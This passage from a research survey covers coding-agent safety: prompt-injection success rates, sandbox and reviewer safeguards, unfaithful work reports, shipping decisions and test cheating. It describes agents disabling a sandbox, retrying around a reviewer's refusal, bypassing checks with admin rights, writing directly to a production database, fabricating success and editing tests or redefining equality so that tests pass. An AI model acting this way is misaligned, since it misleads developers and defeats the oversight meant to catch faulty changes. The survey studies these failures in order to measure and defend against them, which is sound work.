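| Replayed GitHub attacks, one attempt | Not tested | 0 of 43 | 8 of 43 |

OpenAI generates its test attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also uses in training, so its models may have learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack better than others. The same caution applies to OpenAI's internal results for Astra, in which the attack success rate fell to 0.21% from Sol's 3.77%. The Gray Swan result supports the improvement but shows a much larger remaining risk.

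Planted instructions also succeed much more often in tests of complete coding agents than in the system cards. Forever Security, the company whose software had stopped the fake instruction file, reported that Codex obeyed that file in more than 90% of attempts. A different file, which the company wrote for Claude Code, worked about half the time. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks and was looking for ones that worked, so these aren't typical rates. The difference from the system cards may also reflect where the instructions were placed. An agent that ignores instructions on a web page may still obey a file that its harness presents as the project's rules.

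In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), attacks succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4 in 23.3% of cases and against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 in 16.7%. Codex completed 70.0% of the users' tasks, and Claude Code completed 36.7%. If this test had 30 cases, like the benchmark's other sets, two more attacks succeeded against Codex than against Claude Code, and Codex completed ten more tasks. A developer would need each agent's completion rate without attacks to know how much of the difference in completed tasks came from caution.

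### Credit for the model and for its limits

A low attack success rate may reflect the harness rather than the model's ability to resist. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in two harnesses on projects containing planted text. When the text was in a configuration file, attacks succeeded in 31.0% of runs in Codex and 17.1% in OpenCode. The percentages imply only about 40 runs per harness, so that gap could be chance. When the text was in a test file, the rates were 51.3% and 11.8%, which is too large a gap to dismiss. Codex raised an alert more often than OpenCode in both tasks, even though more of the attacks on it succeeded.

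Anthropic's figures allow a rough comparison between improving the model and adding safeguards. In its coding test, adding probes to Opus 4.8 cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded from 7.03% to 2.09%, while replacing it with Opus 5 cut the share to 0.56% without probes. In a separate browser test with ten attempts per scenario, most of the protection came from safeguards. Attacks on Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with "auto mode", which combines probes with a second program that blocks dangerous actions.

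Probes and classifiers have to recognise an attack, and they can miss one. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Restricted permissions limit the harm even when an attack fools the model. For example, an agent that can't read a password can't leak it. For the same reason, Microsoft is developing FIDES, a system that controls the flow of information with deterministic rules instead of relying on the model's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

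Nakibly and Babo recommend giving an agent that reads strangers' issues no secrets and only the permissions its job requires. An agent that labels issues, for example, needs to read them and add labels, but not to change code. They also advise removing hidden text before the agent sees it, but only if outsiders wrote it. Removing all hidden comments stopped every successful attack in their replay, but in practice it would also remove the projects' own instructions.

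A sandbox protects the developer only if the agent can't turn it off. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test in which Cursor's sandbox blocked a planted command. The agent then disabled the sandbox and tried again, though the planted text hadn't told it to. Codex has a second model review certain commands that would run outside its sandbox. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the reviewer's refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying similar commands, while Astra never did. Asking the developer for approval may add little protection. One of the researchers behind the Cursor test told Help Net Security that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tool is unusable otherwise.

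Permissions also can't prevent misuse of an action the agent needs for its job. Eight of the 43 GitHub attacks tried to change an agent's verdict, such as the label it gives an issue. GPT-5.6 Luna followed four of those eight, but only four of the 19 attacks that tried to steal secrets. Removing secrets would have made the thefts harmless, but an issue-sorting agent must still be able to add labels. Nakibly and Babo therefore advise projects never to let a model's verdict open a security gate by itself.

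## Explaining what was done and what went wrong

Developers usually learn what went wrong in a run from the agent's report, which may be a final message, a request for help or the description of a pull request (a set of changes proposed for a project). After a failure, the report may be the only sign that anything is missing.

### Two reports on the same failure

Suppose the agent stops the empty-search crash by editing search.py, but another file, cli.py, sets the return value. That file belongs to root, and the agent can't change it. The agent runs the two tests for empty searches, and one still fails. A careless agent might write:

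> I've fixed the empty-search crash and made the search more robust. I ran into some permission issues along the way, but the core functionality is working and the tests look good. Let me know if you need anything else!

A careful agent might write:

> The fix isn't finished. Empty searches now print "No results" but still return 1 instead of 0. The return value is set in cli.py, which belongs to root. I tried to edit that file and then to change its permissions, and both attempts failed. I saved my edit to search.py but haven't committed it. The message test passes and the return-value test fails. I haven't run the rest of the suite. Could you make cli.py writable for my account so I can finish?

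| What the developer needs | Careless report | Careful report |
|---|---|---|
| The blocker | "Some permission issues" | The file, its owner and the failed attempts |
| Finished and unfinished work | Implies that everything is done | Message fixed, return value still wrong |
| What the agent checked | "The tests look good" | One pass, one failure, the rest not run |
| Help needed | Nothing | Write access to cli.py |
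| Condition for resuming | Nothing | The agent can write to cli.py |

The crash is gone and there were permission issues, so the careless report is partly true. But a developer who trusted it could merge a program that still returns the wrong value. The careful report takes a little longer to read, but the developer can act on it without opening the log.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) recommends that an agent claiming success state which file or version it means, under what conditions it checked the work, what evidence it has and what remains unverified. In one case from the paper, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program that would load it, then assured the user that the plugin would start normally. The plugin hung when the user next tried it. The agent should have reported the test result and added that it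 had not tried the real program.

### What agents put in a request for help

An agent that used ImpasseBench's help tool had to submit a ticket explaining the problem. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 of these tickets, all from runs with persistent barriers. Terra received only the task and the ticket. It rated 74.1% of the tickets as sufficient for the recipient to act on and the other 25.9% as needing important clarification. It also rated four items separately.

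| Item | Tickets that specified it fully |
|---|---|
| Blocker | 99.7% |
| Help needed | 100.0% |
| Condition for resuming | 99.6% |
| The agent's own progress | 64.3% |

Progress here covers completed work, remaining work and what the agent had verified. This information was incomplete in 35.7% of tickets, including nearly all of those that needed clarification. The form may be part of the reason, because it has fields for the blocker, the evidence, the attempted repairs, the help needed and the condition for resuming, but no separate field for progress. Chen and colleagues recommend asking for saved changes, unfinished work and verification status, which would be an easy improvement to try.

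The ranking of models deserves caution because Terra, which rated the tickets, was also one of the eight models that wrote them. Terra rated 92.1% of its own tickets sufficient, the highest share for any model, followed by 87.4% for its close relative GPT-5.6 Sol. Terra didn't know which model had written each ticket, but it may still favour its own style. Favouritism can't explain the whole ranking, though, because Qwen3-Coder 30B was close behind Sol at 86.9%. Nobody has measured whether human readers would agree with the ratings.

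The ratings also don't measure whether the tickets were accurate. Chen and colleagues ran an automated fact check but left out its results after finding mistakes in them. For example, the check sometimes counted a command that succeeded before the sandbox failed as proof that the sandbox still worked.

In a separate experiment with a monitor, they applied a stricter standard. Any error the agent quoted had to appear in earlier output, any repair it claimed to have tried had to match a real command, and the agent had to be ready for outside help before asking. None of Qwen3-Coder 30B's 83 requests met this standard without the monitor. With the monitor, which could fill in part of the ticket from observed errors, 108 of 217 did. A request could fail for reasons other than a false statement, so these figures don't measure honesty alone.

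### Three tests of a report

A tester can check whether a report matches the log, includes everything the reader needs, and gives the agent's real reasons. The careless report above doesn't match the log, because one of the two tests failed. It also leaves out the return value, which the reader needs.

Suppose the agent adds, "I skipped the full test suite because the change was small." The log can show that the agent skipped the suite and that the change was small, but not that this was the reason. The agent might have skipped the tests because its budget was running low. A reviewer can use the commands and results in the log to check for false claims and omissions, but the log has no independent record of why the agent made a choice.

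Testers need to check accuracy and omissions together, because an agent can avoid false claims by saying almost nothing. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that describes it correctly and one that hedges too much. A good scoring method should give the correct description the highest score.

### Claims that the log doesn't support

Yang and colleagues applied the accuracy test to SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. For each randomly selected session, they compared the claims in one report with the log up to that point. Of 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more. Their later detection results imply that roughly one in five individual claims was unfaithful.

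A claim counted as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or didn't fully support it. Some of these claims may have been true, and the figure doesn't show how often agents intended to mislead. One researcher labelled the reports and another verified the labels. Most SWE-chat sessions used Claude models, so the rate may not apply to other agents.

To find out what agents misreport, Yang and colleagues examined 339 other claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Some claims fit more than one category.

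| Problem | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about silent audio as the established cause |
| Evidence from the wrong source or version | 8.3% | The agent reported a new version as healthy after a check of the old one |

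Many of these claims accompanied real work. In the "Done" case, the agent had passed 225 tests, but the pull request still lacked the changes. Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These cases include only problems that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so subtle errors are probably underrepresented.

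*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen et al., 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to an agent's work. The agent had reported its work inaccurately in 22.58% of them. This share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, but problems of all kinds became less frequent per user turn, so inaccurate reports may not have become more common. The growth was not statistically significant within either editor-based or terminal-based sessions alone.

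Blatant contradictions seem to be rarer in small controlled tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) ran 14 agent configurations 18 times each and counted the runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing. Most configurations did none of these, but Gemini CLI did in five runs and Claude Code in two. The lower rate than in Yang and colleagues' study is unsurprising, because the tasks were small and the checks covered only these three faults.

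Admissions of failure may need less checking than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents and report on their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A reviewer with limited time should therefore start by checking the work the agent says is finished.

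An agent can truthfully report that its tests pass and still give the developer the wrong impression, because passing tests may be weak evidence that the feature works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), code passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own final tests had passed, and 47.9% of the time when they had failed. The agent should also say what its tests cover.

A model can do some of this checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report, the preceding log and instructions based on their categories of error. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 59.7% when they only asked it to find such claims. About one in eleven of its flags was wrong. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a second reading confirmed 13 of 15 suspected over-claims. A person should therefore review each flag before it counts against an agent.

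### Fabricated success

An agent fabricates success when it backs a claim of success with false evidence. Zhao and colleagues found this in 26% of their 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. In 15% of the failed runs, it was the agent's main behavior after the run became unrecoverable. A model drafted these and the study's other labels, and people decided the final versions.

In 84% of cases, the fabrication began at or after the step where the run became unrecoverable, and the median case began on that exact step. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not a cause of it. They may be right, but "unrecoverable" means only that the agent did not recover. An agent that starts fabricating results has often stopped looking for a real solution, so the fabrication itself may mark the point where the run became unrecoverable, which could account for some of the pattern.

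Unsupported claims were much rarer in Chen and colleagues' monitor experiment. Without the monitor, Qwen3-Coder 30B wrongly marked its work as verified in 13 of 510 blocked runs (2.5%), according to an AI reviewer. The rate may be lower because the harness let the agent submit work marked as unverified, which gave it an honest way to finish. But the tasks and models also differed, and a false mark is a narrower fault than fabricated evidence. A tester could check whether the option reduces unsupported claims by giving the same agent an impossible task with and without it.

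### Facts that never reach the report

An agent's report can contain nothing false and still omit important facts. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such omissions on 37 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They extracted facts from each agent's log and turned them into 4,799 questions, such as which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did. A model then tried to answer the same questions from different records.

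| What the model could read | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full log | 92.7% |

When the researchers asked the agents the same questions, the agents answered 93.6% correctly. They therefore had most of the missing information but had not passed it on. The gap remained at the end of 30 runs with verified fixes, when the model answered 57.1% of the questions from the reports and 91.9% from the log.

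No developer wants every detail of a run, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target. Xu and colleagues therefore had two models pick the questions that would matter to a supervisor. On the questions both models picked, the scores were 55.3% from the reports and 91.4% from the log. People might have chosen different questions, but the reports seem to omit more than trivia.

One agent working on Django, a library for building websites, found a risk affecting certain custom user accounts but did not disclose it in its reports. If a user changed their password and then opened the site on another device, the site could return a server error instead of logging them out.

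Often the agent mentioned a fact too vaguely to be useful, as the careless report does with "some permission issues". Two human annotators attributed 55% and 59% of the missing information to such vague mentions. Adding a bare mention of a fact to a report made no detectable difference to its score, but adding evidence about the fact raised the score by 18.9 percentage points compared with the mention alone.

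Rewriting the reports with access to the full log, but without making them longer, improved scores by about eight points. Choosing what to include more carefully helps, but a short report will always omit something. Developers can recover some of the missing information by asking the agent, before they close the session, what failed, what it worked around and what might still be wrong.

### Pull-request descriptions

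Reviewers often read a pull request's description first. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,247 descriptions by five agents with the actual changes. A program checked whether each description was long enough for the amount of changed code, whether the types of file it mentioned had changed, and whether its wording fitted the type of task. The program found a clear mismatch in 406 cases (1.7%). The rate was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin.

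This is far below the 37% that Yang and colleagues found, but the two methods detect different things. The program can detect that an agent described new tests without changing any test files, but not whether a claimed fix works. Even for the mismatches it was meant to find, it detected only 54.8% of those that human annotators identified.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes it had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained generic or placeholder text. A reviewer can catch the most obvious mismatches by checking whether the pull request contains any changes.

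### Whether the stated reasons are real

Testing an agent's stated reasons requires an experiment in which the tester changes a suspected cause, checks whether the agent's behaviour changes, and then looks for that cause in its explanation. For the skipped test suite, the tester could run the same task several times with a large budget and several times with a small one. If the agent usually skips the suite only when the budget is small, but always gives the size of the code change as its reason, its explanation leaves out the budget's effect on its choice.

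Anthropic used this method in its 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The result shows that written reasoning can omit a real influence. However, both models are now old and neither was working as a coding agent, so developers can't use these rates to estimate how often a current agent's reports omit one.

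Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve the problem. The agents in Xu and colleagues' study were good at recalling facts about their runs, but the researchers could check those answers against a log. They could not have checked answers about motives this way. A technical explanation is easier to check, because a developer can test whether a particular component caused the silent audio.

An agent can still make its reasons more useful by tying them to something in the log. If it reports that it skipped the test suite because only two minutes were left, the developer can confirm the time and decide whether skipping was sensible. The developer still can't be sure that the time limit was the real reason, so anyone grading an agent's maturity should assess the facts and the decision before giving any credit for the explanation.

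### Whether a confident report makes reviewers less careful

Some evidence suggests that confident wording misleads AI reviewers. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested whether language models could spot agents that falsely claimed success. On a customer-service benchmark, the best of five judges scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple program based on word frequencies scored 0.83. Advani found that the judges relied on confident closing language instead of checking what had changed.

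Yang and colleagues got better results with Astra, which suggests that checking each claim against the log helps, although they also used a newer model and different tasks. Teams that use a model to review agents' work should therefore give it the log and ask it about specific claims.

The evidence on human reviewers is less direct. In Gong and colleagues' data, people accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. This gap is weak evidence that reviewers are hard to fool, because Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched descriptions and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those 234 pull requests. Many may have been unfinished drafts that nobody would have found convincing.

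Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%, so reviewers still merged most of the pull requests with mismatched descriptions. The data can't show whether reviewers missed the mismatch or noticed it and decided the code was good enough. An experiment could settle this by giving reviewers the same faulty change with either a plain or a confident report, then counting how many find the fault.

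## Refusing to ship work that is unfinished or unverified

An agent can report its doubts accurately and still merge the change. Whether it should merge depends on how likely the change is to be right and how much harm it would do if it were wrong.

Refusing to ship can mean three different things, and each has an imitation that a tester needs to catch.

| Situation with the empty-search bug | Right response | Imitation |
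|---|---|---|
| The agent never finds the cause and can only hide the crash | Submit nothing and explain why | Giving up on a bug it could fix |
| The edit looks right, but the test runner won't start | Submit the edit marked as unverified | Marking everything as unverified |
| A colleague has already fixed the bug | Leave the code alone and report this | Declaring a half-fixed bug fixed |

Refusing to ship unfinished or unverified work depends on the state of the work, while refusing a harmful request, such as one to write malware, depends on what the user wants to do. An agent could be strict about malware but careless about tests, so a good score on one kind of refusal is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

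### When a change is worth shipping

Let p be the chance that a change is correct, V the value of a good change and L the cost of a bad one. Shipping gains V with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when:

p × V > (1 − p) × L

Rearranging gives the release rule:

p > L / (V + L)

If the harm from a bad change is nine times the benefit of a good one (V = 1 and L = 9), the agent should ship a change only when that change is more than 90% likely to be good. Suppose two agents each produce the same 100 changes, 70 good and 30 bad. One ships everything, and the other withholds the 40 it doubts most.

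| | Good changes shipped | Bad changes shipped | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships everything | 70 | 30 | 70 − 270 = −200 |
| Withholds 40 | 57 | 3 | 57 − 27 = +30 |

The second agent loses 13 good changes, and a benchmark that counts solved tasks would score it 57%, against 70% for the first agent. But for a developer who merges every change they receive, only the second agent is worth having. Shipping everything would be the better policy only if the harm from a bad change were less than about half the benefit of a good one. That may be true when the bad change is a typo in a help page, but it is very unlikely when it is a faulty database migration.

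The rule works only if the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right. An agent that claims 95% confidence in every change but is right 70% of the time clears the 90% threshold every time and scores −200. A team can correct for general overconfidence by checking past results. If changes with a stated confidence of 97% were right 90% of the time, the team can set the cut-off at 97%. No cut-off helps if the agent is equally confident about its good and bad changes. Rabanser and colleagues found roughly this pattern in most models on customer service tasks.

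Marking a change as unverified gives the agent a middle option, because a person can check it before it does any harm. Suppose the check costs C and always gives the right answer. Checking is then better than shipping directly when (1 − p) × L > C, and better than submitting nothing when p × V > C. With V = 1, L = 9 and C = 0.5:

| Chance that the change is correct | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | Submit nothing |
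| 50% to 94% | Submit it marked as unverified |
| Above 94% | Ship it |

Real reviewers miss some faults, so sending work for review is less attractive than it would be with a perfect reviewer. Review is still the best choice in a wide range of cases, so an agent that can only ship or give up will often have to make a worse one.

### Stopping early and reporting success

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) studied how agents behave when they decide for themselves that work is finished. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests, or steps, on one codebase. In one task, the agent builds an interpreter for the programming language Lua, then upgrades it through four later versions. Each step has a time limit of two to four hours and starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. Each of nine models attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5,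 passed 56.8% of its steps but passed every step of a task in only 18.5% of attempts.

Agents seldom failed for lack of time, as only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used between 24% and 37% of the time limit, leaving 77 to 93 minutes unused. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled a sample of 2,157 final reports without knowing which model had written each one or whether the step had passed.

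| Final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Complete, with no shortcoming named | 52% |
| Names a failing check or missing feature | 26% |
| None | 19% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |

The agents in the second row admitted the gap and refused to present the work as finished. But they stopped with a median of 66 minutes left, and many probably gave up too soon.

A report of completion was barely informative. Steps that agents reported as complete, without naming a shortcoming, failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. The models differed a lot.

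| Model | All steps that failed | Failures among steps it reported as complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

Even Opus 5.5 was right only 74% of the time when it reported completion. Under the release rule, merging changes based on those reports would be worthwhile only if the harm from a bad change were less than about 2.8 times the benefit of a good one. Opus 5.5 reported gaps in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%.

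These rates probably overstate how often agents misjudge ordinary requests. Steps passed 70.2% of the time after a success but only 14.1% after a failure, so many of the failures began with an earlier mistake. In about a fifth of the steps, the agent had to make existing code faster than a reference solution to pass. In 88.2% of the failures on those steps, the code gave correct output but was too slow, which is a milder fault than shipping a broken program.

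Agents often had evidence of a defect and explained it away. One run with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced "not a number" where the documentation required 0. The agent accepted this because it matched the code from the previous release, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed two arguments in an email command to satisfy a test it had written itself, even though this contradicted the specification in its workspace. Fable 5.1 judged 11 methods acceptable after its type checker had flagged them.

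As in the Qwen case, an agent that misreads the specification usually writes tests with the same misreading, so its tests pass. Zeng and colleagues found that successful runs checked the work against something independent more often than failed runs did on the same steps. On a task about encrypted connections, a passing run built an existing conformance test suite and fixed the bugs it revealed.

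More time alone might not help. When the same model passed a step in some runs and failed it in others, the passing and failing runs took about equally long. A criterion for shipping should therefore be based on what the agent checked its work against, and give little credit for how long it worked.

### Changes that nobody needs

Some bug reports describe problems that someone has already fixed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) introduces FixedBench, a set of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks with the correct fix already in place. The agent should leave the program unchanged, though it may edit tests and documentation. Five models in four harnesses made unneeded changes in 35% to 65% of cases.

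The FixedBench agents did much better than those that faced an absent bug in ImpasseBench, partly because ImpasseBench's grading was stricter. They could also usually look up the fix in the project's history. When the researchers removed that history and left the agent to set up the software environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of leaving the code alone fell from 65.0% to 50.0%.

The wording of the request made a large difference.

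| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone | GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report by itself | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is absent | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Telling agents to reproduce the bug helped only when the instruction also allowed them to change nothing. An AI judge found that Sonnet recognised the bug was gone about equally often under both instructions, in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs. But Sonnet edited the code anyway more often when the instruction mentioned only a fix. Extra reasoning effort made no significant difference for GPT-5.4 mini.

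The best instruction also made the models more likely to leave a real bug unfixed. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared another 150 tasks in which a weaker model had tried to fix the bug and failed. Given only the bug report, Sonnet wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the instruction allowed them to report that the bug was absent, the rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

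The agents lost few working fixes as a result, because they rarely solved these tasks under either instruction. Sonnet's success rate fell from 8.7% to 6.0% and GPT-5.4 mini's from 5.3% to 2.9%, and both drops could be due to chance. The more serious harm is that a developer who hears the bug is gone may close the report. The agents' trust in a faulty fix resembles the acceptance bias in *SWE-Residual*.

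A tester should therefore give the agent each bug in three states: untouched, half-fixed and fully fixed. An agent that always edits will fail on the fully fixed version, and one that declares the work done too readily will fail on the half-fixed one. Separating harmless edits from harmful ones also helps, because FixedBench counts any change to executable code as a failure. In 47.1% of Sonnet's runs with unneeded edits, the AI judge found an edit that made no meaningful difference to the program's behaviour. Such an edit won't break anything, but a reviewer still has to read it.

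### Tests that contradict the request

Passing tests can be the wrong goal. If the developer wants empty searches to return 0 but an old test still expects 1, the agent should write code that returns 0, leave the test failing and report the conflict. It should not make the test pass by returning 1, by rewriting the test, or by detecting when the test is running and returning 1 only then.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, deliberately gave agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the request. In the "one-off" version of a task, they changed one expected result so that it contradicted the request. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added one that contradicted it, so no honest program could pass both. The agents were told to put the request first, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to modify the tests, so any pass meant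 that the agent had cheated.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks built from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods, such as redefining equality so that every comparison succeeded.

Some models cheated much less on the conflicting tasks when they could submit a short phrase that asked for human intervention and ended the run. This option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The wording of the instructions also affected cheating. On short programming puzzles, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a looser version of the instructions and 1% under the strictest. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, loosening the instructions raised its rate only from 54% to 66%.

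Hiding the tests from agents reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but lowered performance on the normal tasks. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still write code that returned special answers for particular tests.

Newer models still have this problem. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on SWE-bench at a rate of 81%. That doesn't necessarily mean it cheats more than GPT-5, because the wording of the instructions can change these rates so much. In one of the paper's examples, the task asked the agent to preserve a defence against hijacked login sessions, but someone had altered a test to conflict with that defence. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed, so the change met the usual standard for shipping.

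SpecGuard looks for conflicts between the request and the tests before the agent starts. One model turns the request into a specification in Lean, a formal language, without seeing the tests, and a second model translates the tests into Lean. The system then tries to prove that no program can satisfy both. The proof applies only to the translations, so a mistranslation can produce a false conflict. In a manual check of 60 proofs, 52 used faithful translations.

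| With GPT-5.6 Sol | SpecGuard | Five votes by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts declared conflict-free | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Conflicts left "inconclusive" | 34.9% | 0% |
| Sound tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard misses far fewer conflicts mainly because it can answer "inconclusive" instead of giving a verdict. A team that held back the inconclusive tasks along with the flagged ones would catch about 92% of conflicts but delay roughly 24% of sound tasks. On 22 real conflicts from GitHub, SpecGuard identified nine, missed one and was inconclusive about twelve. Biyani and Dvijotham treat "inconclusive" as the correct answer when the request doesn't determine the behavior the test checks, and a coding agent in that position should ask the developer.

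### Declining a bug before trying to fix it

Researchers in automated program repair, where software fixes bugs without a programmer, have studied a more cautious policy called abstention. *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025) proposed skipping bugs that a repair agent was unlikely to fix, mainly to reduce computing costs. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) then tested the idea on 174 bugs that people at Google had reported.

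Their system has two filters. Before the repair agent starts, one model reads only the bug report and estimates the chance of success. If the estimate is below 50%, the system skips the bug. After the agent produces a patch, the system runs the available tests. A second model then describes what a correct fix should do, judges the patch against that description, and gives a confidence score.

| Filters | Bugs that remain | Chance that a patch is correct |
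|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Skip unlikely bugs | 39 | 21% |
| Also reject patches judged incorrect | 33 | 29% |
| Also require a fairly high score | 25 | 35% |
| Also require a very high score | 12 | 53% |

The strictest filter setting reduces the number of patches a developer would review to find a good one from about nine to about two. Even 53% is far below the 90% needed for automatic merging in the earlier example, so these filters are useful for deciding what a person should review but can't replace the person.

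Much of the improvement comes from discarding bugs that the agent could have fixed. In 20 attempts per bug, the agent found a correct patch for 47 of the 174 bugs. The published percentages imply that the first filter kept only about 17 of those 47, along with a sixth of the other 127. Reporting only the success rate of the remaining patches would hide this loss, so a test of refusal should also count the correct work an agent withholds.

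The confidence scores were more useful than the model's yes-or-no judgements. Cambronero and colleagues note that their abstention scores don't have to match real success rates, as long as bugs the agent is more likely to fix get higher scores. Such scores are enough when a team has past results it can use to choose a cut-off. A developer who wants to apply the release rule directly still needs a probability that matches the real success rate.

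Using both filters also worked better than using the second alone, even though both could read the bug report. The researchers suggest that a model is more easily persuaded once it can see a finished patch. If so, an agent should estimate its chances of success before it starts work and compare that estimate with its confidence at the end.

### Breaking a rule it can recite

An agent may skip a check even though it knows that the check is required. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Feature That Has Never Worked*, describes this from his experience of building a live-music app with Claude Code and other agents. He required the agent to log its mistakes, and by early April the log contained 64 incidents. He classed 31 as putting speed before verification. In 19, the agent knew a rule, could explain it and broke it anyway. (An incident can belong to both groups.)

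On 2 April, the app failed to mark a concert as live while the band was on stage, and Meiklejohn told the agent. The agent changed the production database directly, though it had a rule that all database changes must go through migrations. This also removed the best test of the real repair, which was whether the software would update the concert by itself. On other occasions, the agent merged changes before the tests had finished, or used administrator rights to bypass failing checks.

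Meiklejohn concludes that agents drop their procedures when they perceive urgency. This is plausible, and the agent gave the same reason when he asked, but an agent's account of its own motives is weak evidence. The log has no comparison with similar non-urgent work. It also comes from one developer's project, and the agent wrote the entries itself.

A developer writing for O'Reilly saw similar behaviour with no deadline. He had told his agent to fix every known problem before the next release. Over about six weeks, it proposed postponing fixes more than a dozen times, and once quoted his rule against postponing them as it did so. Urgency may make the behaviour worse, but it doesn't seem to be necessary. He later addressed this with a rule that let the agent finish a reply without proposing further work. The behaviour had not returned when he wrote, though he had tried the rule only in his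 own projects.

Meiklejohn's remedy was to enforce rules with programs instead of relying on the agent to remember them. These programs block direct database writes, for example, or reject a change whose tests are out of date. In *Babysitting the Agent*, published a month later, he reports adding 52 such checks in two weeks. Each stopped the mistake it was written for, but the agent still claimed that something worked when it didn't in 11 of the 22 incidents in the first week and 16 of the 34 in the second. After one redesign, 543 tests passed, but the main banner was a black rectangle and visitors couldn't click the cards below it. The incident counts don't show whether the checks reduced the error rate, because he doesn't give the number of changes the agent made each week.

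### The agent's judgement or an outside gate

An outside gate is a check that blocks a merge until the change meets some condition, usually that the tests pass or a person approves. It applies regardless of the agent's own assessment of the change.

Agents judge finished code poorly, which is a good reason to have a gate before shipping. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. The agents usually submitted once their own tests passed, and on average they completed 51% of the chains. When asked to review finished implementations, models judged correctly only 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Requests that built on an undetected mistake failed about twice as often as those that built on sound code, so a gate that catches a mistake early also protects later work.

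The researchers then added an outside check. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Average completion rose to 59%. The agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes with this message, and between a quarter and a half when they were also told which test had failed. But the repairs sometimes damaged other code, and the share of chains in which a passing test later failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points. The check also used hidden tests that defined the right answer, which few real projects have.

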